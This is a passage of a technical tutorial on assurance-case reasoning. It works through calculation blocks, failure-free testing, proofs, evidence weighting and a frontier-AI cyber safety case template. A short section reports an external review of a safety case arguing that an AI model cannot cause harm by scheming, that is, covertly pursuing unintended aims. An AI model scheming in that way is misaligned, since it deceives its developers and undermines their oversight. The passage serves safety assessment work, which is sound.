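For the claim that the sensor reports a temperature within 2 °C of the true value, plant 2 is equivalent to plant 1, because both keep the sensor between 10 and 60 °C and recalibrate it every year.

A reviewer can check the temperatures and the maintenance schedule in plant 2. If a later author wants to claim that the sensor survives an earthquake, the wording shows that nobody has compared the two plants for earthquake conditions.

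## Calculation: deriving a value or a proof

Some claims need a figure that nobody has measured directly. Engineers may know how long a computer takes to answer each kind of request and how often each kind arrives, but not the average response time over all requests. A calculation block is used to derive that figure. Its parent claim states the result, its subclaims state the inputs, and its argument contains the formula that connects them, usually with a reference to a theory that justifies it. Bloomfield and Rushby say this block is much like a decomposition, except that its claims are about the values of quantities. The step that added 3, 4 and 2 ms to meet a time limit could go in either kind of block, and it would need the same side-claim in both.

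The side-claim of a calculation usually has three parts:

- the formula is right for this situation;
- the assumptions behind the formula hold;
- the inputs use the same units and describe the same population under the same conditions.

A reviewer can check the arithmetic in a minute, so these conditions deserve most of the attention.

A few calculations need no empirical inputs. For example, we can calculate without measuring anything that a 32-bit millisecond timer wraps around after 2³² ms. As an exception, Bloomfield and Rushby allow a branch of a case to end in a calculation instead of evidence, presumably for claims of this sort.

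### An average retrieval time

Rushby illustrates calculation with a computer that keeps recently used data in a cache, a small fast store, and everything else in a slower main memory. He gives no figures. Suppose the computer finds 90% of the data it needs in the cache, a retrieval from the cache takes 2 ms on average, and a retrieval from memory takes 50 ms on average. (Real memory is far faster, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.) The average retrieval time is:

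0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 1.8 + 5 = 6.8 ms

The three figures are the subclaims, and the parent claim is that the average is 6.8 ms. A side-claim might read:

> Every retrieval comes from the cache or from memory, and all three figures come from the same workload and cover the whole time from request to answer.

If the engineers started timing memory retrievals only after the cache search had failed, they left out the 2 ms search. Including it raises a memory retrieval to 52 ms and the average to 7.0 ms. A mismatch in workload can cause a larger error. If the 90% was measured on a quiet night and the computer finds only 70% of its data in the cache during a busy day, the daytime average is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 16.4 ms. Workload errors are also harder to notice than unit errors, which often give absurd answers, because the result still looks plausible.

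Engineers rarely know an input exactly, so subclaims often give limits instead. In this example, they could be "at least 90%", "at most 2 ms" and "at most 50 ms", and the parent claim would become "at most 6.8 ms". The direction of each limit matters. The average rises as the computer finds less in the cache, so a subclaim of "at most 90%" would put no useful upper limit on the average.

The result doesn't support a claim about the worst case. If control software needs its data within 10 ms, an average of 6.8 ms doesn't show that the data will always arrive in time, because one retrieval in ten takes about 50 ms. Some retrievals could take much longer, because the 50 ms is also an average. If 999 memory retrievals in 1,000 take 40 ms and the other takes 10 seconds, the average is still about 50 ms. To support a worst-case claim, the author needs to use the longest possible time for each source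 instead, and a formula that takes the larger of the two.

Authors also have to decide how much arithmetic to show. In the power grid case, the simulation tool did the arithmetic outside the diagram. The model that Netkachova and colleagues used had more than 1,500 state machines, and each run produced roughly 4,000 to 32,000 events and took about five minutes. That is too much to draw as calculation blocks, but the case did need a separate claim that the simulator was trustworthy. A calculation block is more useful when reviewers may want to dispute one input, such as the 90% above, without re-examining the rest.

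### Two redundant channels

Suppose a reactor's shutdown system has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down alone, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. Each channel has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000, and the author wants a pfd for the pair.

If the channels fail independently, the author can multiply:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000

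The side-claim is that a failure of one channel makes a failure of the other no more likely. This is a strong claim, because the channels may share a power supply, run the same software or depend on the same technician for calibration. Engineers call a failure that disables both channels in this way a common-cause failure.

Suppose 10% of each channel's failures come from shared causes and always disable both, while the remaining 90% occur independently. The two contributions are:

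- shared causes: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- separate causes: (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00000081

They add up to about 0.000101, or roughly 1 in 10,000. The pair's pfd is therefore about 100 times higher than in the first calculation, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes.

An author who knows nothing about the dependence can still put an upper limit on the pair's pfd. The channels can't fail together more often than either one fails, so the pair's pfd is at most 0.001. It would be exactly 0.001 if the channels always failed on the same demands, and zero if they never did. This limit is a Fréchet bound, a standard result in probability that Bloomfield and Rushby apply to confidence in claims.

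| What the author can support about dependence | pfd of the pair |
|---|---|
| The channels fail independently | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% of each channel's failures disable both | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Nothing | At most 1 in 1,000 |

The subclaims about the individual channels are the same in every row, so more testing of each channel alone would not show which row applies. If the author knows nothing about the dependence between the channels, they can't claim any benefit from the second one.

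The common-cause share also affects how engineers should spend money. Adding a third channel that the same shared causes would disable leaves the pfd at about 1 in 10,000, although multiplying three independent pfds would give 1 in a billion. Reducing the shared causes from 10% of failures to 1% lowers the pfd of the two-channel system to about 1 in 91,000. The share is an input to the calculation, so it needs its own subclaim and evidence, for example from failure records of similar equipment.

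Separate components don't guarantee independence either. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard to detect, such as a slow leak that barely changes the readings. Each channel fails on one in ten of these hard demands and never on the others, so its pfd is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as before. Even if nothing connects the channels, both fail on a hard demand with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The pair's pfd is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

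In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. They ran the programs on a million inputs and found that several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An author who relies on two development teams to justify multiplying failure probabilities therefore needs more than proof that the teams didn't talk to each other.

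### Testing without failures

The figure of 1 in 1,000 for a channel can itself come from a calculation. Engineers test the channel with many simulated demands and, if it never fails, work out how large its pfd could plausibly be.

Let p be the pfd that the engineers want to rule out exceeding, here 0.001, and let n be the number of demands. If the true pfd were p, the chance of success on one demand would be 1 − p, and the chance of success on n independent demands would be:

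(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true pfd were higher than p, the chance of a perfect run would be even smaller. The engineers choose a small number a, such as 0.01, and run enough demands to bring this chance down to a. They call 1 − a the confidence, which is 99% here. To find n, they solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = a

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(a), and therefore:

> n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

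For p = 0.001 and a = 0.01, this is −4.60517 / −0.0010005 ≈ 4,602.9, which the engineers round up to 4,603 demands. For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and n is 2,995.

| pfd at most | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A target ten times stricter requires about ten times as many demands, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more.

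The 99% means that if the pfd were worse than 1 in 1,000, a run of 4,603 successes would happen less than 1% of the time. The probability that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 is a different quantity and would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the tests.

The wording of the subclaim matters too. In their manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby start with "passed N tests" but point out that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures don't count. A system that fails every second demand passes 4,603 tests in about 9,206 demands. They change the subclaim to N successive failure-free demands "and no other failures". The new wording also prevents a team from restarting the count after each failure and reporting only the last run.

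Bloomfield and Rushby draw the step from this subclaim to the pfd as a substitution, with a side-claim that the statistical model is valid and that the analyst has applied it correctly. Drawing it as a calculation puts the formula in view but leaves the conditions the same:

- **The demands are representative.** Their mixture and conditions must match those in service, as in the HARMONICS work.
- **The demands are independent.** Suppose a team runs 4,600 tests by repeating 46 scenarios 100 times each, and the software always responds to a given scenario in the same way. The repeats add nothing, and 46 successes support a pfd of only about 1 in 10 at 99% confidence.
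- **The judge of outcomes is correct.** If the test oracle misses half of all failures, 4,603 apparent successes support a pfd of 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000.
- **The software hasn't changed.** Fixing a fault halfway through creates a different program, and the successes of the old version count only if somebody can justify carrying them over. The program in the tests must also be the one that goes into service.

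The 99% accounts only for chance in which demands came up. Bloomfield and Rushby put doubts about the oracle or the test procedure in a separate branch of the case. They also consider a larger calculation that would cover both kinds of doubt, using a Bayesian network, which is a model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. This might justify more confidence than simpler, conservative methods, but experts would have to supply full probability distributions for things like the soundness of the oracle, and their estimates might be wrong or change from one day to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such distributions are seldom credible, so the larger calculation is unlikely to help in this example.

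Testing also becomes impractical for very strict targets. If each hour of flight counts as one demand, demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence would require about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or more than 500,000 years of continuous operation by one aircraft.

### Proof as a calculation

Rushby counts a machine-checked proof about a model or design as a calculation. The parent claim is that the model has a formally stated property. The subclaims supply the facts the proof starts from, and logical rules replace the numerical formula. A proof can cover every possible input, which no practical number of tests can do for most programs.

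For example, suppose a reactor has three temperature sensors and software that orders a shutdown when at least two of them read high. The developers want to prove that one faulty sensor can neither prevent a necessary shutdown nor cause an unnecessary one. They assume that at most one sensor is faulty and that a working sensor reads high exactly when the temperature is above its limit.

If the temperature is above the limit, at least two working sensors read high, so the rule orders a shutdown. If it isn't, at least two working sensors don't read high, so at most one sensor does, and the rule doesn't order a shutdown. These two cases cover every situation the assumptions allow, so the proof is complete.

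A computer could check this proof by listing the possible readings. For a real program, the proof may be too long for anyone to follow, so the case needs a claim that the proof tool is trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar trade-off for static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. If people inspect the code instead, the case has to show that the reviewers are effective rather than that the tool is sound.

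The proof is correct whatever happens in the plant, but its conclusion applies only while the assumptions hold. If a technician miscalibrates two sensors so that both read 20 degrees low, the reactor can overheat without a shutdown. Two working sensors may also disagree near the limit, with one reading 299.9 °C and the other 300.1 °C. The assumption that at most one sensor is faulty needs evidence and perhaps its own calculation, since a shared cause could affect two sensors just as it could affect two channels.

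The developers have proved a property of the rule, so a further step has to connect the proof to the running system. The program might contain a typing mistake that makes it read sensor 2 twice and never read sensor 3, and then a fault in sensor 2 alone could cause a shutdown. The connecting step is a substitution. Its side-claim would be that the installed program follows the rule, which covers the source code, the compiler and the hardware. If the developers prove the property of the source code directly, this step is shorter, but they still need to justify the compiler and the hardware.

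### When verified systems fail

Wi-Fi security is a well-documented example of a gap between a proof and a system. Under the WPA2 security standard, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the exchange keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven nevertheless found a serious attack. An attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again. When the device receives it, the device installs the same key a second time and resets a counter that must never repeat a value under one key. Once values repeat, the attacker can decrypt some of the traffic. The attacker never learns the key, so the properties in the proof still hold. The formal model didn't cover when a device should install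 the key.

In CAE terms, the calculation was sound, but the step from its result to the higher-level claim was not. Arguing that "the exchange keeps the key secret, therefore the traffic is secret" would have required a side-claim that devices use the key safely once they have it. Stating that side-claim wouldn't have revealed the attack, but it would have given reviewers a reason to examine how devices install keys.

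In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for similar gaps in software by reviewing and testing three distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. The systems' developers had formally verified important parts of them. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. The bugs came from false assumptions about the unverified parts, mostly where verified and unverified code met. This is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. It also suggests that ordinary testing of partly verified systems is most useful at those boundaries. A testing toolkit that the researchers aimed there could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

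## Evidence incorporation: from observation to claim

Proofs and calculations depend on observations, such as test results, inspection records or failure histories. An evidence incorporation block links an observation to a claim at the bottom of the case. Unlike the premises of the other four blocks, an observation is neither true nor false, so the rules of logic can't determine whether it justifies the claim.

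Bloomfield and Rushby assess evidence steps differently from reasoning steps. A reader can accept a reasoning step by understanding its justification, but belief in an evidence step rests on the evidence itself. To assess that belief, they draw on epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and express the strength of the belief as a probability. If the evidence is strong enough, they treat the claim as true and use ordinary logic in the reasoning steps that follow.

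### Evidence assembly

Test results on their own are only data. Bloomfield and Rushby call them evidence once somebody has linked them to a claim, and they want the results packaged with their provenance, which is information about how people produced them. They call this work evidence assembly. For the reactor channel that passed 4,603 simulated demands, the package might contain:

| Item | What a reviewer can check |
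|---|---|
| Results | Every demand and every failure, including those in abandoned runs |
| Test suite | Which demands the engineers simulated and how they chose them |
| Test oracle | How the engineers distinguished a correct response from a failure |
| Test platform | The hardware and the test harness |
| Versions | Which software the engineers tested, and against which requirements |

A team can bind the package together with a cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the files. Almost any change to a file changes the code, so a reviewer can tell whether somebody has swapped one version's results for another's.

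A checksum establishes little beyond that. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes that every claim about a record of work involving AI agents should state its assumptions and what it does not establish. In one example, a record of a human approval is protected by a checksum and an outside record of the date. These support the claim that the approval record is unchanged and existed by that date, but they can't show that the person read what they approved. Similarly, if the reactor team's oracle missed half the failures, the checksum would show only that the wrong results hadn't been changed.

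Some evidence that looks like a single judgement combines many. For example, one of DO-178C's 71 objectives is that "software load control is established". That objective's definition covers every file of executable code and parameter data, so somebody has to check the loading safeguards for each file and combine the answers. Bloomfield and Rushby treat combining evidence as the normal case and prefer teams to do this outside the argument, with tools made for that kind of evidence. Otherwise the diagram could end up with a branch for every test. Keeping the details outside also makes changes easier. After rerunning a few tests, the team updates the totals in the evidence package and revisits the argument only if the claim above the evidence no longer holds.

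### Was it the real system, and were the tests sound?

The side-claim of an evidence incorporation block is mostly about provenance. For the reactor channel, it might read:

> The engineers tested version 3.2 of the software, the version in the plant. The oracle and the test equipment are trustworthy, and the engineers correctly followed a sound test procedure.

Each part needs its own support. For instance, a version number may not be enough to show that the tested software is the same as the installed software, because developers can build version 3.2 twice with different compiler settings, and the test team may have received a build with extra error checks. Comparing the checksums of the tested and installed files would show whether they are the same.

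Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) point out in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* that an assessor's confidence can also depend on the tools and technique used and on the experience of whoever created the evidence. If two inspection reports both record no defects, a reviewer has reason to trust the one whose author has inspected fifty similar programs more than the one whose author has inspected none.

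### Measured claims and useful claims

Good provenance shows that the tests happened as described, but somebody still has to work out what they mean for the system. Assurance 2.0 therefore uses two steps. In the first, the evidence supports a measured claim, which states what the evidence is. In the second, a substitution block derives a useful claim, which states what the evidence means. Bloomfield and Rushby give this example:

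- Measured claim: testing achieved MC/DC coverage with no faults.
- Useful claim: there is no unreachable code.

The measured claim is about a test campaign, and a test engineer can check it against the records. To judge whether the useful claim about the code follows from it, a reviewer needs the theory of coverage testing. Separating the two also lets one measured claim support several useful claims, some more strongly than others. For example, a coverage result is good evidence that the code has no unreachable parts but poor evidence that every number in a lookup table is right.

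A hypothetical example in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* would be clearer if it went from evidence to claim in two steps. Its claim is that staff will take an AI system offline within a day of the system's safety claim becoming false. The evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the test represents real conditions. A defeater is based on evidence that people won't follow the protocol under pressure. The example could first use the test to support the measured claim "in the test, staff took the system offline within a day", which could be settled almost completely from the records. It would then be clear that the defeater applies only to the second step, from the test to a real emergency.

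Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind had attached evidence directly to claims, with no argument connecting them. One of these claims was that its test tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would require. The reviewers wanted an argument explaining why the evidence established this.

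They also found that the strength of the evidence depended on the claim. The test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment, which is the claim needed for a safety decision.

### The aircraft that came back

Stating the measured claim exactly can change the conclusion. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked the Statistical Research Group in New York where extra armour would most improve the survival of its aircraft. Armour is heavy, so it couldn't go everywhere. Examiners had counted the bullet holes in aircraft that returned from combat:

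| Section of aircraft | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of the aircraft | 1.8 |

The fuselage had the most damage of the three named sections. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that concluding from this that the armour should go there already makes a useful claim. The measured claim beneath it might at first be "the fuselage is the part of the plane with heaviest damage". This is about damage, whereas the useful claim is about survival. Asking how to get from one to the other draws attention to the fact that every aircraft in the table survived. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore reword the measured claim: the fuselage is the part that can survive the heaviest damage. The engine now looks like the place for armour, because aircraft with heavy engine damage presumably didn't return. People usually attribute this advice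 to Abraham Wald, a statistician in the group.

The new wording still goes beyond what was counted. A strictly measured claim would be "on the aircraft that returned, the fuselage had more holes per square foot than the engine or the fuel system". To make any claim about survival, the author also needs a side-claim about where bullets hit all the aircraft, including those that were lost.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the engine and fuselage have the same area, and that 100 aircraft are each hit once in the engine and another 100 once in the fuselage. If 60 of the first group and 95 of the second return, the examiners count 60 engine holes and 95 fuselage holes. Engine hits brought down 40 aircraft and fuselage hits only 5, so the engine needs the armour. But suppose only 63 aircraft were hit in the engine, 100 were still hit in the fuselage, and 95% of each group returned. The examiners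 would again count about 60 engine holes and 95 fuselage holes, even though engine hits were no more dangerous.

Only a side-claim that hits were spread roughly evenly over the aircraft can rule out the second explanation. The discussion in *Selection bias and bombers* (2008) supports this side-claim for wartime gunnery on the grounds that the guns' typical error may have been larger than an aircraft.

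In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman (2016) finds a "solid germ of truth" in the story but very little evidence for its best parts. According to the website We Are The Mighty, Wald never told the military to put armour where the holes weren't, but devised a technical method of estimating where enemy fire had hit the lost aircraft. If so, his contribution was to the side-claim, which the popular version leaves out.

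### How much does the evidence weigh?

Suppose an engineer reads a report on validating a test oracle and says she is 95% confident that the oracle is sound. We can learn little about the report from that figure, because she may have been just as confident before reading it. To find out what the report contributed, we need to compare her confidence before and after.

Let C be the claim and E the evidence. P(C) is the prior probability, which is somebody's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence. P(C | E) is the posterior probability, their confidence afterwards. A confirmation measure is a formula for how much the evidence supports the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several, including one from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

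> Keynes = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

It is zero if the evidence changes nothing, positive if the evidence supports the claim, and negative if the evidence counts against it. The logarithm can use any base, and the figures below use base 10.

Another measure comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. It uses the counterclaim, "not C", and compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

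> Good = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

A measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim uses the same two probabilities but always falls between −1 and 1:

> Kemeny–Oppenheim = [ P(E | C) − P(E | not C) ] / [ P(E | C) + P(E | not C) ]

The last two have a practical advantage, because it is usually easier to estimate how often an unsound oracle would pass a given exercise than to estimate directly the probability that an oracle is sound.

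Suppose a sound oracle has a 0.9 chance of passing a validation exercise. (It might fail because the people running the exercise make a mistake.) How much a pass is worth depends on the chance that an unsound oracle would pass too. If the exercise is easy, that chance might be 0.3. If engineers plant subtle errors for the oracle to catch, it might be only 0.05. The ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C) is then:

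- easy exercise: 0.9 / 0.3 = 3
- hard exercise: 0.9 / 0.05 = 18

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. A prior of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. The easy exercise raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 3/4 = 0.75. The hard exercise raises them to 18 to 1, a probability of 18/19 ≈ 0.95.

| Chance that an unsound oracle passes | Ratio | Posterior | Keynes | Good | Kemeny–Oppenheim |
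|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.26 | 0.89 |

A sound oracle is equally likely to pass in every row, so the ratios differ only because the probability of passing under the counterclaim differs. An exercise that a sound oracle was certain to pass would raise the ratio in the second row only from 3 to about 3.3. Making the exercise harder for an unsound oracle is much more effective.

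The posterior still depends on the prior. If the engineer initially gave the oracle a 1% chance of being sound, the hard exercise would raise this to only about 15%. The evidence is as strong as before by Good's measure, but the claim is still probably false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the measures to judge whether the evidence justifies a claim, and the posterior to express confidence in the claim further up the case.

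Evidence that supports a claim doesn't necessarily support everything the claim implies. Suppose someone draws a playing card and truthfully reports that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises 13-fold, from 1/52 to 1/4. The ace of hearts is red, yet the probability that the card is red is 1/2 both before and after the report. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assurance case writers should assess how well evidence supports the useful claim, and that each part of a compound claim needs its own evidence.

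### Evidence that would look the same either way

In their manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a team that supports the claim "the oracle is sound" with extensive validation against the previous version of the system, whose requirements were slightly different. An oracle compares test outcomes with the requirements, so the old validation doesn't show how well the oracle handles the new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without further information, the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is zero and the evidence has no value.

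That is right if people doubt only whether the oracle can handle the changed requirements. If they also doubt whether it can handle the unchanged ones, the old validation does help. Suppose they give it a 0.5 chance of handling each group correctly, independently of the other. The validation might raise the chance for the unchanged requirements to 0.9, but the chance for the changed ones stays at 0.5. The chance that the oracle is sound overall then rises from 0.25 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. More validation of the same kind could never raise it above 0.5. An author could show this by splitting the claim in two, one part for each group, so that the part about the changed requirements has no evidence beneath it.

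Evidence can count against a claim that it appears to support. I. J. Good gave an example using the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that aren't ravens. The first also has 100 black ravens, and the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. We pick a bird at random and get a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so seeing a black raven is evidence against the claim.

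Something similar can happen when a code inspection finds no defects. Suppose careful inspections of large programs find nothing one time in 20, while hasty ones find nothing half the time. A report of no defects is ten times as likely after a hasty inspection as after a careful one. An author who cites the report to show that the team inspected the code carefully is citing evidence against that claim.

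### Why different evidence adds more than repeated evidence

Suppose the easy exercise has raised confidence in the oracle from 0.5 to 0.75. If the oracle is a program that always gives the same answers, it would pass the exercise again whether or not it was sound, so a second run leaves confidence at 0.75.

Now suppose that another engineer compares the oracle's rules with the requirements and finds no discrepancy. Suppose also that the chance of this is 0.9 for a sound oracle and 0.3 for an unsound one, whatever happened in the exercise. If E1 is the exercise and E2 the comparison, then:

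> P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence. On the right side, the numerator is 0.9, and the denominator is the overall chance of finding no discrepancy after a passed exercise, which is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The factor is therefore 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, and confidence rises to 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9. For the repeated exercise, the numerator and denominator are both 1, so the factor is 1 and confidence does not change.

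New evidence is most valuable when it would be surprising given only the earlier evidence, but expected if the claim is true. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a team that has already run many successful tests would do better to try static analysis, because further successes would not be surprising.

However, using two methods doesn't guarantee diversity. If the engineer and the oracle's developer both relied on the same mistaken requirement, the comparison would find no discrepancy even though the oracle was wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* discusses detecting new cyberattacks through automated analysis of dark web chat groups and through intelligence from companies' security centres. How diverse these two methods are depends on how often one detects attacks that the other misses. A team could check this by comparing past records.

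### Can people estimate these probabilities?

These formulas need figures that nobody can look up, such as the chance that an unsound oracle would pass. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby don't describe how experts should produce such figures or what value of a measure is high enough. It also cites interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number.

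*Defeater Cards* adds the concern that people can manipulate quantitative measures to create an illusion of rigour. In the earlier example, an author who put the chance of an unsound oracle passing at 0.05 instead of 0.15 would raise the posterior from 0.86 to 0.95, and a reviewer would struggle to prove either estimate wrong.

People can misjudge probabilities even when they have all the figures. In a standard experiment, participants estimate the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects 1% of the population, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and test positive, and 99 healthy people also test positive. The chance is therefore 10 in 109, or about 9%, but the average answer is 85%.

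Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people in such experiments are judging how strongly the result supports the diagnosis. The ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10, so the support is considerable. If so, people's instinct for weighing evidence is defensible, but a reviewer who relies on it could treat a claim with a 9% chance of being true as nearly established. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that people who write and evaluate cases will state whether they mean probability or support, and will apply Bayes' rule, which gives the 9%.

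Their main reply to the sceptics is that numbers are optional. Assessors can use words such as "low", "medium" and "high", and ask whether the evidence would be surprising if the claim were false. Asking this question was enough to expose the problem in the oracle example. Numbers can also help with "what if" experiments and consistency checks. For example, Keynes' measure also equals log [ P(E | C) / P(E) ], so experts can estimate it in two ways. In the easy exercise, P(E) is 0.6, and 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, the same as 0.75 / 0.5. An expert who put the posterior at 0.9 would get a ratio of 1.8 from the posterior and 1.5 from the likelihood, and would have to reconsider.

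Bloomfield and Rushby propose a verbal scale that assigns a number to each term, including "neutral" (0.5), "confident" (0.9) and "very confident" (0.99). If evidence changes an expert from neutral to confident, Keynes' measure is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". But for an expert who starts out neutral, this measure can't exceed 0.30, even if the evidence makes them certain. Good's measure is 0.95 for the change from neutral to confident and 2.0 for neutral to very confident. A fixed threshold for Keynes' measure would therefore be much harder to reach for claims that people already half believe. A team that uses the verbal scale still has to choose a measure that suits the expert's initial confidence.

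In Barrett and colleagues' review of the DeepMind case, two reviewers tried the qualitative approach, sorting the evidence into five categories from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The review gives no numerical estimates in its main text because the probabilities were highly subjective, the items of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers found that the process made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". Bloomfield co-wrote the review, so this criticism doesn't come from opponents of the method.

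The reply therefore succeeds in part. People can ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false without assigning any numbers, and asking is worth the small effort. But an evidence step is sound only if the weight of the evidence crosses some threshold, and a regulator can't tell from "moderate confirmation" whether the evidence has reached the threshold for a reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest setting thresholds through numerical experiments, but these would need the kind of estimates that the sceptics distrust. A team that uses no numbers can still guard against wishful thinking by writing down, before the tests begin, which results would count against the claim.

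## A worked case: from a broad safety claim to claims that can be checked

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents a CAE argument that an AI system isn't capable enough to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The argument is a template, so a developer would fill in the results for its own system. The paper explains each step from a very broad top claim down to test results.

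The template no longer works for the strongest AI systems, because nobody can now argue that they lack dangerous cyber skills. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The template is still a good example of how the blocks fit together, and anyone can use it to find exactly which of its claims are false for Astra.

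*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* later rebuilt parts of the template by the Assurance 2.0 method.

### The branch in outline

The template describes each danger as a "risk model", which combines an attacker, a method of attack and a target. It ranks attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. "Uplift" means that an attacker who uses the AI system performs like someone in a higher tier.

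The branch below covers one type of attacker, the "technical non-expert", who could be a data analyst with up to $1,000 to spend and several weeks to work. The next tier up, the "cybersecurity apprentice", has one to three years of professional experience. The tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must retrieve a string of characters hidden in a target system.

| Parent claim | Block | Subclaims or evidence | Side-claim | Support for the side-claim |
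|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk | Decomposition by area of harm | One claim each for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and so on | The areas are complete, and their combined risk is acceptable | Outside assessments, hazard analysis |
| It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Decomposition by kind of attack | The system gives no uplift in conventional attacks; it poses no risk of novel attacks | These two kinds cover all cyberattacks | None (assumption) |
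| It gives no uplift in conventional attacks | Decomposition by risk model | One claim per risk model | The developer chose the right risk models | Outside risk modelling or validation |
| It can't uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure | Substitution, combined with a decomposition | The system stays within the threshold on a discovery test suite and on an exploitation test suite | The tasks and thresholds are adequate | A further argument, resting on experiments and expert opinion |
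| It stays within the threshold on the discovery suite | Decomposition by way of testing | One claim per evaluation setup | The setups are adequate | Expert opinion |
| It stays within the threshold in one setup | Substitution | In that evaluation, it didn't score above the apprentice baseline | The evaluators brought out the system's full ability | A further argument about elicitation |
| It didn't score above the apprentice baseline | Evidence incorporation | The results, with an independent review | Not stated | None |

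The further arguments in the fourth and sixth rows each have a side-claim that the template leaves as an unsupported assumption. The side-claim in the second row is also unsupported. All three are claims that a list is complete.

### Splitting the risk

The side-claim for the top step covers completeness and the combined total, but not interactions between the areas of harm. For example, someone could use an AI system to break into a laboratory and steal data on a dangerous virus. The system might know too little biology to count as a weapons risk, and the break-in might do little damage as a cyberattack. The subclaims about weapons and cyberattacks would both be true, but the theft could still be a disaster. The developer would also have to claim that no combination of areas creates a risk that the separate claims leave out.

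The next step divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Goemans and colleagues regard the two as opposites that logically cover every attack, so they offer no evidence for this step. But their definitions leave a gap. A conventional attack uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", while a novel attack uses speculative AI capabilities for methods that are currently unknown. A technique that researchers have published but no criminal has used fits neither definition, because it is known but hasn't been observed in use. Defining a novel attack as "any cyberattack that isn't conventional" would close the gap, but the claim about novel attacks would then cover more and need more evidence.

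The same step also changes the property without saying so. The parent claim is about risk, but the subclaim for conventional attacks is about uplift. Suppose a criminal gang uses the system to launch ten times as many attacks as before, with the same skill. The gang hasn't moved up a tier, so there is no uplift, but the expected damage may be ten times higher. To make the step deductive, the author would need a side-claim like this:

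> The system can add to the risk from conventional attacks only by moving an attacker into a higher tier.

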